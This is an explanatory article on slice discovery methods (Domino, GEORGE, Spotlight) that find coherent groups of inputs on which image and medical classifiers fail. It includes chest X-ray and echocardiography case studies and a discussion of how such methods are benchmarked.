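# Slice discovery: finding coherent groups of inputs on which a machine-learning model fails

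## What slice discovery is, and how it reverses equivalence partitioning

Slice discovery is a way of testing a trained machine-learning model. It searches a set of labelled examples for groups of inputs that share a recognisable feature and on which the model fails unusually often. Researchers call such a group a slice. For instance, photos taken in snow form a slice of a photo collection, and patients under ten form a slice of a hospital's records. A slice discovery method is an algorithm for this search.

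In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran one such algorithm, Domino, on a widely used image classifier that they were using to detect cars. The groups it returned included photos taken from inside a car, photos of race cars and photos of police vehicles. A developer who knows about such a group can collect more training data for it, avoid using the model on it, or retest it each time the model changes. Retesting would use slices in a way that software testers have long used equivalence classes.

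### Equivalence partitioning and its reversal

Suppose a museum's ticket program charges nothing for children under 6, half price from 6 to 17 and full price from 18. The specification divides ages into three classes, and impossible ages such as −1 make a fourth. A tester using equivalence partitioning picks one value from each class, say 3, 10, 40 and −1, and runs four tests instead of a hundred. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the syllabus for the entry-level certificate of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), explains why one test per class is enough. The tester expects the program to process every member of a class in the same way, so a defect that shows up for one member should show up for any other. That assumption is reasonable for the ticket program, because the programmer probably wrote one branch of code for each price.

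These classes exist before anyone has seen a failure. They come from the required behaviour rather than the code, so, as ISTQB points out, the tests stay useful when the implementation changes but the requirements do not. The tests are therefore suited to regression testing, which checks that a change has done no harm. A regression class is a fixed group of inputs, with a pass criterion, that testers rerun whenever the model changes.

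An image classifier has no specification of this kind. "Detect pedestrians" does not divide the possible images into classes that a network will treat alike. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes equivalence classes as extremely difficult to define for such inputs. *TopoMap* (2025) states that nobody has applied the existing partition techniques directly to deep-learning software. That seems a little too strong, since Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, had already adapted the idea to neural networks in driving systems. In their scheme, an expert proposes the classes, and the tester may have to split a class in two when a new test case behaves differently from the other members.

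Slice discovery starts with the model's errors and learns the partition from them, rather than from the expert's initial guess. The members of a slice are not interchangeable in the way the ticket ages are, so a single test cannot represent the whole slice. If the model gets 40% of a slice wrong, a tester who draws one member at random will usually see a pass, and five random members will all pass about 8% of the time. Testing a slice therefore means running many members and measuring the error rate. Slices may also overlap, which ISTQB's partitions must not. For example, a photo of snow at night can belong to both a snow slice and a night slice.

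### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong, for an accuracy of 95.0%. Snow appears in 200 of the 10,000 images, and the model gets 80 of those wrong. Its error rate is 40% on snow images and 4.3% on the rest. If the developers cut the snow error rate to 5%, the 80 errors fall to 10 and the total falls to 430, but overall accuracy rises by only 0.7 percentage points, to 95.7%.

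A large regression on snow would also barely change the overall figure, which is more worrying. An update could raise the snow error rate from 5% back to 40% and worsen the overall figure by only 0.7 points. If it also fixed 70 errors elsewhere, the overall figure would not change.

In software built on large language models, one new failure is weak evidence that anything important has broken, because a new version can be more accurate overall and still get wrong some cases that the old version got right (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026). The overall score doesn't show which behaviour has changed. Their paper, *CASPER*, takes an intermediate approach from earlier work, which is to divide the test suite into slices and fail the new version if its performance drops below a threshold on at least one of them. *CASPER* describes automatic slicing for this purpose as an open research problem.

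### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a definition that covers most of the methods. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its correct label and $h$ the trained model. For each slice $j$, let $S^{(j)}$ equal 1 if the input belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. Let $\ell$ be a measure of performance, such as accuracy, for which higher is better. The model underperforms on slice $j$ if

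$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=0] - \epsilon .$$

In words, a slice is weak when average performance is worse inside it than outside by more than a margin $\epsilon$, which the user chooses to suit the application. In the snow example, accuracy is 60% inside and 95.7% outside, a gap of 35.7 points, which exceeds the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues set in their experiments. After the repair, the gap is 0.7 points, so snow no longer counts as a weak slice.

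The method receives the model and a labelled dataset, but not the values of $S$. It returns a set of slicing functions. Each one takes an input together with its label and gives back 1 or 0, for "in the slice" or "not in the slice". The dataset should be one that the model did not train on. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, explain why: deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes left there reveal little about how the model will do on fresh inputs. (Their own definition compares the slice with the whole population instead of with the rest. For a slice as small as the snow photos this hardly matters: the gap is 35 points instead of 35.7.)

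Eyuboglu and colleagues count the output as a success if, for every true slice, at least one slicing function picks it out with precision above a threshold $\beta$. Precision is the share of the inputs picked by the function that belong to the slice. This standard is lenient because it ignores how much of the slice a function misses and doesn't penalize extra functions that match no real weakness. For example, a function that picks 10 of the 200 snow photos and nothing else has perfect precision, though it misses 95% of the slice.

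### Why "all the errors" is not an answer

The inequality alone has a trivial solution, which is a slicing function that returns 1 for exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. Accuracy inside this slice is zero, so it satisfies the inequality for almost any margin. The slice is useless, though, because it only restates which inputs the model fails on, and nobody can determine whether a new input belongs to it without first finding out whether the model gets that input wrong.

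Reading through the raw errors is not much better. The car detector made 155 errors on 50,000 images, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found it slow and difficult to spot trends among them by eye. In several of the 155, the model was right, because the image showed a car but was labeled "not a car". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) uses a random sample of misclassified images as the baseline that a slice discovery method should beat, because such a sample has a high error rate but its images are unlikely to have anything in common.

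Experiments in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) show the difference. The method looks for a compact region of similar inputs where the model does badly, and the experiments compared the regions it found with the individual examples on which the model did worst. On photos of faces, the worst examples were a mix of hidden faces, bad lighting, blur and poor framing. The regions were more coherent. One held faces in profile, and another held mostly young children. On Amazon reviews, almost all the worst examples had star ratings that contradicted the text, so the labels were at fault. One of the regions held reviews in Spanish. The model, trained only on English sentences, consistently judged them negative, which is a problem a developer can act on.

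Slices therefore need to be coherent, meaning that their members share one feature that a person can name. The name also lets people judge whether the weakness matters to them. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a self-driving car company, which might not care that a model misses photos of car interiors, and a Formula 1 broadcaster, which would care a great deal if it missed race cars. Coherence is hard to measure, though. Yu and colleagues argue that there was no proper way to measure it without slices labelled in advance, and propose a measure based on how densely the members of a slice are linked as near neighbours.

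### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed the weak slices that other researchers had reported and sorted them by cause.

Some slices are rare in the training data, so mistakes on them add little to the total error that training is meant to reduce, and the model may never learn to handle them. For example, speech recognition systems performed worse for African American speakers than for white speakers, and researchers traced the gap to the racial make-up of the training recordings.

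Others come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately created one by selecting celebrity photos so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together, with a correlation of 0.8. They then trained a model to detect neckties. It correctly classified 99.1% of all people without neckties, but only 51.9% of the people without neckties who wore glasses.

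The remaining cause is wrong labels concentrated in one group. Researchers who trained a model to classify malformed heart valves labeled the scans with automatic rules. Such rules can consistently miss a whole group of cases, and the model then learns the mistake. Wrong labels in the test data also make a model appear to fail on a group, but this needs a different fix because the model may be right and the labels wrong, as with the Amazon reviews.

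### Clustering embeddings and searching attributes

A table of loan applicants has columns for age and income, but a photo has only pixels, and two photos of snowy streets may share almost no pixel values. Methods for images therefore begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. The network under test already produces an embedding, and d'Eon and colleagues used the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer of their face classifier. Domino instead uses a separate model that places images and text in the same space, so it can look up phrases that lie near a group of photos.

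Clustering then sorts the points into groups of near neighbours. A common tool for this is the Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as if they came from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre, a spread and a share of the data. A standard way to fit the model is to start from rough guesses, calculate the probability that each point came from each cloud, use those probabilities to re-estimate the centres, spreads and shares, and repeat until the estimates settle. Each point then has a probability of belonging to each cloud. For example, suppose two clouds on a line have equal shares, standard deviations of 1, and centres at 0 and 4. A point at 1 belongs to the left-hand cloud with probability 98%, and a point at 2 is equally likely to belong to either.

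This procedure doesn't use the model's errors, so every method has to add them at some step. One option is to cluster all the inputs and then compare error rates between clusters. Domino fits the correct labels and the model's predictions together with the embeddings, which favours groups that share a type of error. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) fits its mixture to the misclassified inputs alone. Every member of such a cluster is therefore a failure, so the cluster by itself gives no error rate for inputs of that kind.

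The other family of methods searches combinations of named attributes. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy table of 16 loan applicants, for whom a model makes 13 correct predictions (81%). The search groups the applicants by every combination of sex, age band and ethnicity, drops groups with fewer than four members, and ranks the rest by accuracy. The model is 100% accurate for women, 67% for men, and 50% for men aged 30 to 50. Each group is defined by a rule that anyone can read and apply to a new applicant.

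The rules are clear, but they can rest on little evidence. The group "men aged 30 to 50" contains only four people, and the model is wrong about two of them. If the model had the same 19% chance of error for everybody, a group of four would still have two or more errors about one time in six, and a search checks many groups, so some will probably look bad by chance. Real tables are larger, but they also allow far more combinations. These methods also find only weaknesses that the attributes describe. Images need labels first, such as the objects in each picture, and if nobody recorded the snow, no combination of columns will reveal it. Clustering can find the snow without such a record, but then someone has to work out what the images in the cluster have in common.

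### Three questions for every case

Researchers can check whether a method recovers a weak slice only where they know the slice in advance, usually because they created it, as with the neckties. Domino passed that test, though one success is little evidence of how often a method fails. The ten photos it ranked highest in one of its slices (the basis of a score called precision-at-10) all showed people with glasses and no tie.

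A discovered slice's high error rate may not hold for new inputs of the same kind. A method that searches for errors may collect a group's failures and leave out its successes, a selection effect that makes the model look worse on that group than it is. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices as a source of hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, a developer needs the complete slice, meaning all the inputs that fit the description, including those the model handles correctly.

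It is clear whether a new input belongs to a slice such as "men aged 30 to 50". A person can also sort new photos by a phrase such as "taken from inside a car", but may not agree with the learned slicing function on every photo. The function needs the correct label as well as the input, so it can be used on a test set but not on unlabelled inputs. Domino's slicing function also uses the model's prediction, so the same photo can drop out of the slice if an update changes that prediction. A tester who wants a fixed class therefore has to save the list of members or write a rule that does not depend on the model.

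## Chest X-rays: clustering a model's own representation

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and is easy to see on an X-ray. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, so a classifier that detects collapsed lungs is most useful on patients without a drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a common chest X-ray classifier was much worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain, then sorted all the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether the patient had one. The team scored each group by AUC, the probability that the model ranks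 a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. The overall AUC of 0.87 gave little sign of this gap, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where one label covers several distinct subclasses and nobody has recorded which image belongs to which. An expert can list likely subclasses in advance and label them in the test data. This extra labelling showed that a hip-fracture model caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures, compared with 98.1% of all fractures. The test set had just 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four. On limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original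 labels had marked only 60% of the diseased joints as abnormal, so the model had probably learned from wrong labels.

Labelling subclasses and reading errors take a lot of expert time, so the team also tried clustering. They ran k-means on the values in the classifier's last hidden layer for all test images of one class. K-means places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. They then chose a pair of clusters with very different error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. The clusters did not help on the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

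### GEORGE: clusters within each class

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) built on this result with GEORGE, a four-step method for finding the subclasses and then repairing the model.

1. Train a classifier in the usual way on the broad labels, such as "benign" and "malignant".
2. Record the last hidden layer for every training image, and compress it to one or two dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
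3. Cluster the images of each class separately. The software chooses the number of clusters by checking how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the next one. It then splits the clusters further, because ordinary clustering tended to miss small groups, and those were often the ones with high error rates.
4. Train a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

The last step replaces the usual training goal, the average loss over all images, with

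$$\min_f \; \max_{c} \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in cluster $c$ and $\ell$ is now a loss, so lower is better. Even a very small cluster can therefore determine the whole objective.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on datasets with known subclasses. In Waterbirds, 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land, so the background is a misleading clue. In the celebrity photos, the task is to detect blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. The digit task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with most of the 8s removed. The skin-lesion images are real clinical data. For each subclass, the table shows the purity of the best-matching cluster and the share of the subclass in that cluster.

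| Subclass | Share of its class | Purity of cluster | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Benign lesions, no coloured patch in image | about half | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

GEORGE reached these values in every run, except for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and the biopsy group (70%).

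The clusters captured most of each rare group, but often included many images that the model handled well, which diluted the failures. For example, the original bird classifier was right on 76.8% of its worst cluster but only 63.3% of its worst true subclass. This dilution is the opposite of the selection effect. Even so, the worst cluster's accuracy was a far better sign of the problem than the overall accuracy of 97.3%.

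Retraining with the impure clusters still raised accuracy on the worst subclass, from 63.3% to 76.2% for the birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for the celebrity photos, but it lowered overall accuracy by one or two points. With the true subclass labels, the same training procedure reached 89.3% on the worst subclass of the celebrity photos.

Retraining barely changed the AUC on the biopsied skin lesions, which went from 0.875 to 0.876. Using the true labels instead of the clusters gave 0.875, so better clusters would not have helped. These lesions may be hard to tell from malignant ones, and doctors had also needed a biopsy to diagnose them. Finding the group was still useful, because a hospital that set its alarm threshold from the overall figures would catch fewer cancers among the difficult lesions than it intended. The overall AUC was 0.957, partly because many benign images contained a brightly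 coloured patch that made them easy to classify.

### Spotlight: a search for the worst region

GEORGE divides up every class, including the parts where the model does well. The method that d'Eon and colleagues published in 2021, Spotlight, searches the same kind of representation for one bad region at a time, and the region can cross class boundaries. It gives each image a weight

$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0),$$

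where $x_i$ is the image's position in the representation, $\mu$ is the centre of the window and $\tau$ controls how narrow it is. An image at the centre has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 at the edge. The search starts with a window wide enough to cover the whole dataset. It then moves and narrows the window to maximise the weighted average loss, $\sum k_i \ell_i / \sum k_i$, while keeping the total weight $\sum k_i$ at or above a minimum $S$.

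The minimum keeps the search from choosing an isolated mistake over a group of mistakes. Suppose six images lie along a line. An isolated mistake at position 0 has a loss of 5, and its neighbours at −1 and 1 are correct, with a loss of 0. Three more mistakes, at 9, 10 and 11, each have a loss of 3. Without a minimum, the window shrinks onto the isolated mistake, where the average loss is 5. With a minimum of $S = 2$, a window centred on 0 has to include the neighbours, because no image can weigh more than 1. If $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the average loss is 5/2 = 2.5. The same window centred on 10 has an average loss of 3, so the search chooses the group of three.

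To find another region, Spotlight multiplies each loss by $1 - k_i/\max_j k_j$ and searches again. In the example, the losses at 9, 10 and 11 drop to 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the next window covers the isolated mistake and its two correct neighbours. Those three images may have nothing in common. The method will always return another region, so the user has to judge whether it is meaningful.

The choice of $S$ also limits which slices the method can isolate. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset, found the smallest windows too selective to show a common theme and the largest too inclusive, and settled on 2% for images. A group that makes up 0.5% of a dataset can supply at most a quarter of the weight in a 2% window, so the rest has to come from nearby inputs outside the group.

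Spotlight's own trial on chest X-rays was inconclusive. On about 6,000 images labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy", it picked out X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and X-rays with very high contrast. Both groups were also easy to spot among the model's worst individual errors. d'Eon and colleagues could not interpret the other regions Spotlight found and said they lacked the radiology expertise to do so.

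### When the failing group stands apart

Both methods assume that the model's representation separates the group the model fails on from the rest. Sohoni and colleagues argue that it must, at least partly. If two subclasses have the same correct label and their features have identical distributions, the model must be wrong equally often on both, because its prediction depends only on the features. So if accuracy differs between the subclasses, their feature distributions must differ too, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference in the features.

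This means that more of the weak subclass lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, along with every other kind of mistake. Clustering also needs the members of the weak subclass to lie close to one another, which the argument doesn't show. If they don't, the user gets back the set of all errors.

Whether they lie close together depends on what the model has learned. The collapsed-lung classifier relied on drains, so its representation encoded them and k-means could separate the two groups. A model is less likely to encode a feature it doesn't use. This probably happened with the hair-colour classifier, whose best cluster for blond men had a purity of only 0.14. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from a separate, general-purpose image model, purity rose to 0.93, and accuracy on the worst group after retraining rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other three datasets, though,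 the classifier's own features worked better. Similarly, d'Eon and colleagues worry that if a model learns the background instead of the bird and its representation mostly describes backgrounds, no window in it can single out a type of bird.

Later medical work is divided on whether to use the classifier's own features. *LADDER* (2024) maps them into a space shared with text. On medical images, including mammograms, its precision-at-10 was 50% higher than that of Domino and another method that clustered directly in the shared space. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), Halimi, Themyr and Abreu argue against using the model's features at all. Training teaches a network to ignore nuisances such as sensor noise, so the features may suppress the irregularities that cause errors. Sohoni and colleagues' argument implies that irregularities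 that change the prediction can't disappear completely from the features, but they might not form a cluster.

Halimi and colleagues cluster X-rays by how their signal divides between coarse and fine detail. AUC varied more between these clusters than between random clusters of the same sizes and class mix, in some cases nearly twice as much. Software can assign a new X-ray to one of the clusters without its label. But the differences did not match anything obvious in the images or the patients' demographics, so the clusters are not coherent.

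In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) tested how well a model's features predict its errors. They studied EchoNet and PanEcho, which use heart ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat. For each set of features, they trained a simple predictor of the estimation error and used it to reject the ultrasound studies with the highest predicted error. Using PanEcho's own features left PanEcho's error at 5.75 points, averaged over all possible cut-offs, the same as with no rejection. Using EchoNet's features reduced PanEcho's error to 5.21 points. PanEcho is the larger model and had far more varied training data, and Kabra and colleagues suggest that its errors may be spread more thinly across its representation. If so, clustering may become less useful as medical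 models get broader.

### Groups found in later medical studies

Many of the groups that researchers can name involve a device or something else that medical staff added. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) clustered a classifier's features separately for patients with and without the disease, and recovered the chest-drain shortcut on two public datasets. The shortcut also seemed to explain why such classifiers performed differently for men and women, which had long been a puzzle. In one of the datasets, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Once Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant.

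They also found a previously unreported shortcut in a model for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Among patients without the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the images from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best. This pattern is expected if the model uses the cables as a sign of disease.

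Kabra and colleagues found that both of their heart models did worse on poor-quality views and on videos recorded with a contrast agent. EchoNet's average error was 14.8 points on the contrast videos, compared with 6.6 overall. The cause is fairly clear, because EchoNet's training data is public and contains no contrast videos. It is also easy to tell which videos belong to this group, since staff know when they have injected a contrast agent.

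Other groups correspond to the angle of the X-ray. Yu and colleagues ran their method on CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, and found a slice of frontal views among ill patients and one of left-side views among healthy patients. Most CheXpert images are frontal, so the frontal slice is weak evidence of anything. Hospitals also tend to record the view, so breaking down the model's results by view would reveal the same weakness.

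Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tested whether slice discovery could recover weaknesses they had deliberately created in classifiers. When side views were rare in training, precision-at-10 was 0.62 with image embeddings, while the affected group made up 0.30 of all errors. When they instead corrupted the labels of one group, both figures were 0.67, so clustering the images added nothing. The precision scores are optimistic because Liu and colleagues counted only the best of up to five slices, and a user who doesn't already know the weakness can't tell which slice is best.

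Researchers in Bern have done the most extensive search of real chest X-rays. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a simplified Domino that forms groups without correct labels. They fitted it on one set of images and measured the groups' accuracy on another, so the error rates hold for new images from the same source. Accuracy was near 90% for most chest X-ray groups but below 60% for some, and it was only 5% for one group of 738 skin lesions. In the follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined 15 groups from a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, a wider spread than they found by dividing patients by age, sex, race or type of image.

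The lowest of those figures, 61%, is about typical of the model's positive predictions. Like the original Domino, the method also clusters on the model's predictions, and the model classified almost every X-ray in this group as positive. The group's accuracy is therefore close to the share of those positive predictions that were correct, and the model's overall figures imply that roughly 60% of all its positive predictions were correct. The 5% skin-lesion group may have a similar explanation, since only 17 of its 738 lesions were malignant and the model must have classified nearly all the benign ones as malignant.

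The model was 76% accurate on a more informative group, which contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on this group. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on sick and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images known to show pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a change of about three points could be due to chance.

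Several of the 15 groups remained unexplained. Two of them had similar patient and image records, yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The groups also depended on the embedding. An embedding trained on medical images produced four groups linked to lung disease, while a general-purpose embedding produced none. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, object that clinicians may not be able to tell from such groups what failed or why. Their method instead predicts named attributes, such as age band and image quality, from each image and uses those attributes to form the groups. These groups are easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the attributes first.

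Clinicians have confirmed few of these groups. A radiologist labelled the drains in the 2019 study, and the biopsy records in GEORGE's skin-lesion data reflect doctors' decisions. Olesen and colleagues labelled the ECG cables themselves, though they are not experts. Bissoto and colleagues matched their groups to recorded patient and image data, and recommend that specialists examine those that remain unexplained. Even for chest drains, the clearest slice, estimates of how often they appear differ. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' radiologist found drains in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in their test set. In another sample of the same X-ray collection, the figure was below 50%, based on labels used by Olesen and colleagues, some of which came from non-experts.

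## Domino: 1,235 tests of finding known slices

A radiologist or a patient record can sometimes confirm a group that a method returns, but can't show how many weak groups the method missed. To measure that, Eyuboglu and colleagues repeated the necktie experiment on a large scale. They built 1,235 tests, each around a model with a weakness they had chosen, and used them to compare Domino with earlier methods.

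### Building a test

Each test consists of a dataset, a model that does badly on one group in it, and a hidden record of which inputs belong to that group. To get this record, Eyuboglu and colleagues started with datasets that already had detailed labels. ImageNet sorts 1.2 million photos into 1,000 classes and arranges the classes in a hierarchy, with "sports car" under "car". CelebA lists 40 attributes for each of about 200,000 celebrity photos. The medical data were 377,110 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, and 12-second recordings of brain activity (EEG) for detecting seizures.

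The researchers picked a task and a second feature to define the slice, then altered the data to create one of the three common causes of weak slices. To make a slice rare, they removed examples until it made up between 1% and 10% of its class. To create a spurious correlation, they selected examples so that the feature correlated with the label at between 0.2 and 0.8. To create a slice with wrong labels, they mislabeled each member with a probability between 1% and 30%.

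They trained a new network on each altered dataset and kept the test only if accuracy was at least 10 points lower inside the slice than outside. They then fitted the slice discovery method's slicing functions on a validation set, applied them to a separate test set, and compared the output with the hidden record.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Wrong labels | All trained models | Simulated models |
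|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 | 1,111 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 | 462 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 | 1,603 |

Correlations account for 57% of the tests with trained models, so a method's average score over these tests mostly reflects how well it handles correlations.

### Why some of the models are simulated

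A trained model may also be weak on groups that nobody labelled. Suppose researchers train a bird detector to rely on blue skies, and it also misses penguins. A method that returned the penguins would have found a real weakness, but the benchmark would count that result as a failure.

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added tests in which a program, rather than a network, makes up the predictions. For natural images, these predictions are right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside (80% for the medical data). Because the program scatters the errors outside the slice at random, there is probably no other coherent weak group to find.

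The simulation also scatters errors at random inside the slice, which a real model is unlikely to do. A model that misses snow photos, for instance, probably misses those with heavy snow more often. A simulated model also has no internal representation, so these tests can't measure how well a method works on the model's own features, which GEORGE and Spotlight normally use. Scores were often higher on simulated models than on trained ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected this, because trained models probably had unlabelled weaknesses and smaller accuracy gaps.

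### Precision-at-10

A slicing function gives every test input a probability of belonging to its slice, which puts the inputs in order. To calculate precision-at-10, the researchers take the ten highest-ranked inputs in each discovered slice, find the share that belong to the hidden group, and keep the best result:

$$\text{precision-at-10} = \max_j \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} s_{jr},$$

where $s_{jr}$ is 1 if the input at rank $r$ in discovered slice $j$ belongs to the hidden group, and 0 if it does not.

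Suppose the hidden group is 200 snow photos in a test set of 10,000, and a method returns three slices whose top tens contain 1, 8 and 3 snow photos. Precision-at-10 is 0.8, from the second slice. That slice might have 400 members, only 20 of them snow photos, so 95% of it would be something else and it would miss 90% of the snow photos. The score would still be 0.8 if the slice contained all 200 snow photos and only two others.

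Gaps like this occur in practice. Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on the Waterbirds photos. Domino's precision-at-10 was 53%, the highest of the five methods they tried on that network, but on average only 5% of the matched slice belonged to the target group. Yu and colleagues reran 886 of the benchmark's public tests and also calculated average precision, which includes lower ranks. On slices with wrong labels, Domino's precision-at-10 was 52%, but its average precision was 31%.

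A slice can also be too narrow and still get a perfect score. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point to an example in the Domino paper where the weak group was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned photos of men wearing glasses. All of those photos belong to the weak group, but a user who looked at them might wrongly conclude that the model has a problem with men.

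Chance can also raise the score, because only the best slice counts. Suppose neckties and glasses each appear in half of the photos, with a correlation of 0.2. People with glasses and no tie then make up 20% of the photos, so ten random photos contain two of them on average. If a method returned ten random slices, the top ten photos of the best slice would contain about four such people, for a score of 0.4. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, ten random slices would score about 0.1.

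### Step one: embed images and text together

Domino first embeds every input with a model that handles both images and text. For natural images this is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place each image close to the text that describes it. A photo of a snowy street should therefore lie near the words "snowy street". Eyuboglu and colleagues reasoned that this embedding space would group images by features that people put into words, which should make the slices more coherent.

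CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly and can't process EEG recordings, so the team trained similar models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and on 6,254 EEG recordings paired with neurologists' reports. Domino doesn't need access to the internals of the model under test, so it also works on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

### Step two: cluster by content and error

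The second step fits a Gaussian mixture model, but each cluster has two more properties besides its centre, spread and share of the data. One is how often each correct label occurs in the cluster, and the other is how often the model makes each prediction there. Domino looks for the clusters that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S^{(j)}{=}1)\; P(z_i \mid S^{(j)}{=}1)\; P(y_i \mid S^{(j)}{=}1)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S^{(j)}{=}1)^{\gamma}.$$

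$z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. The four factors are the cluster's share of the data, how well the embedding fits the cluster, how common the correct label is in the cluster, and how common the prediction is there. $\gamma$ determines how much the last two factors count.

For example, an image might lie equally near two clusters, A and B, of the same size and spread. Its correct label is equally common in both, but its predicted label is three times as common in A as in B. With $\gamma = 0$ the labels have no effect, and the image is equally likely to belong to either cluster. With $\gamma = 1$ the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of A, and with $\gamma = 5$ they are 243 to 1 ($3^5$). Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$ in their experiments, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1.

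Such a large weight is reasonable because small differences add up across 128 dimensions, the size to which Domino compresses long embeddings. If the image were about 2% closer to B in squared distance, that alone would cancel the 3-to-1 advantage at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 10$, it would take about 17%. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried adding the model's loss to the embedding as one more number and clustering in the usual way. This often failed to find the weak slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

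A high $\gamma$ can inflate a slice's error rate through a selection effect. Suppose a cluster consists mostly of car interiors, and the model predicts "not a car" for 90% of its members. When the model correctly recognises an interior as a car, that prediction is rare in this cluster. If "car" is the usual prediction in another cluster, a high $\gamma$ pushes the photo there, even if its content fits less well. The slice then loses some of the group's correct predictions, so its error rate is higher than the group's. Precision-at-10 doesn't detect this, because it only measures whether the top ten belong to the group.

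Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult without known slices to check against. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering it if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them. Their walkthrough code sets $\gamma$ to 20 for the necktie model and 40 for the car detector. When Plumb and colleagues tuned Domino on 20 models with known weaknesses, it found 48% of the weaknesses at $\gamma = 5$, 72% at 10 and 60% at 20.

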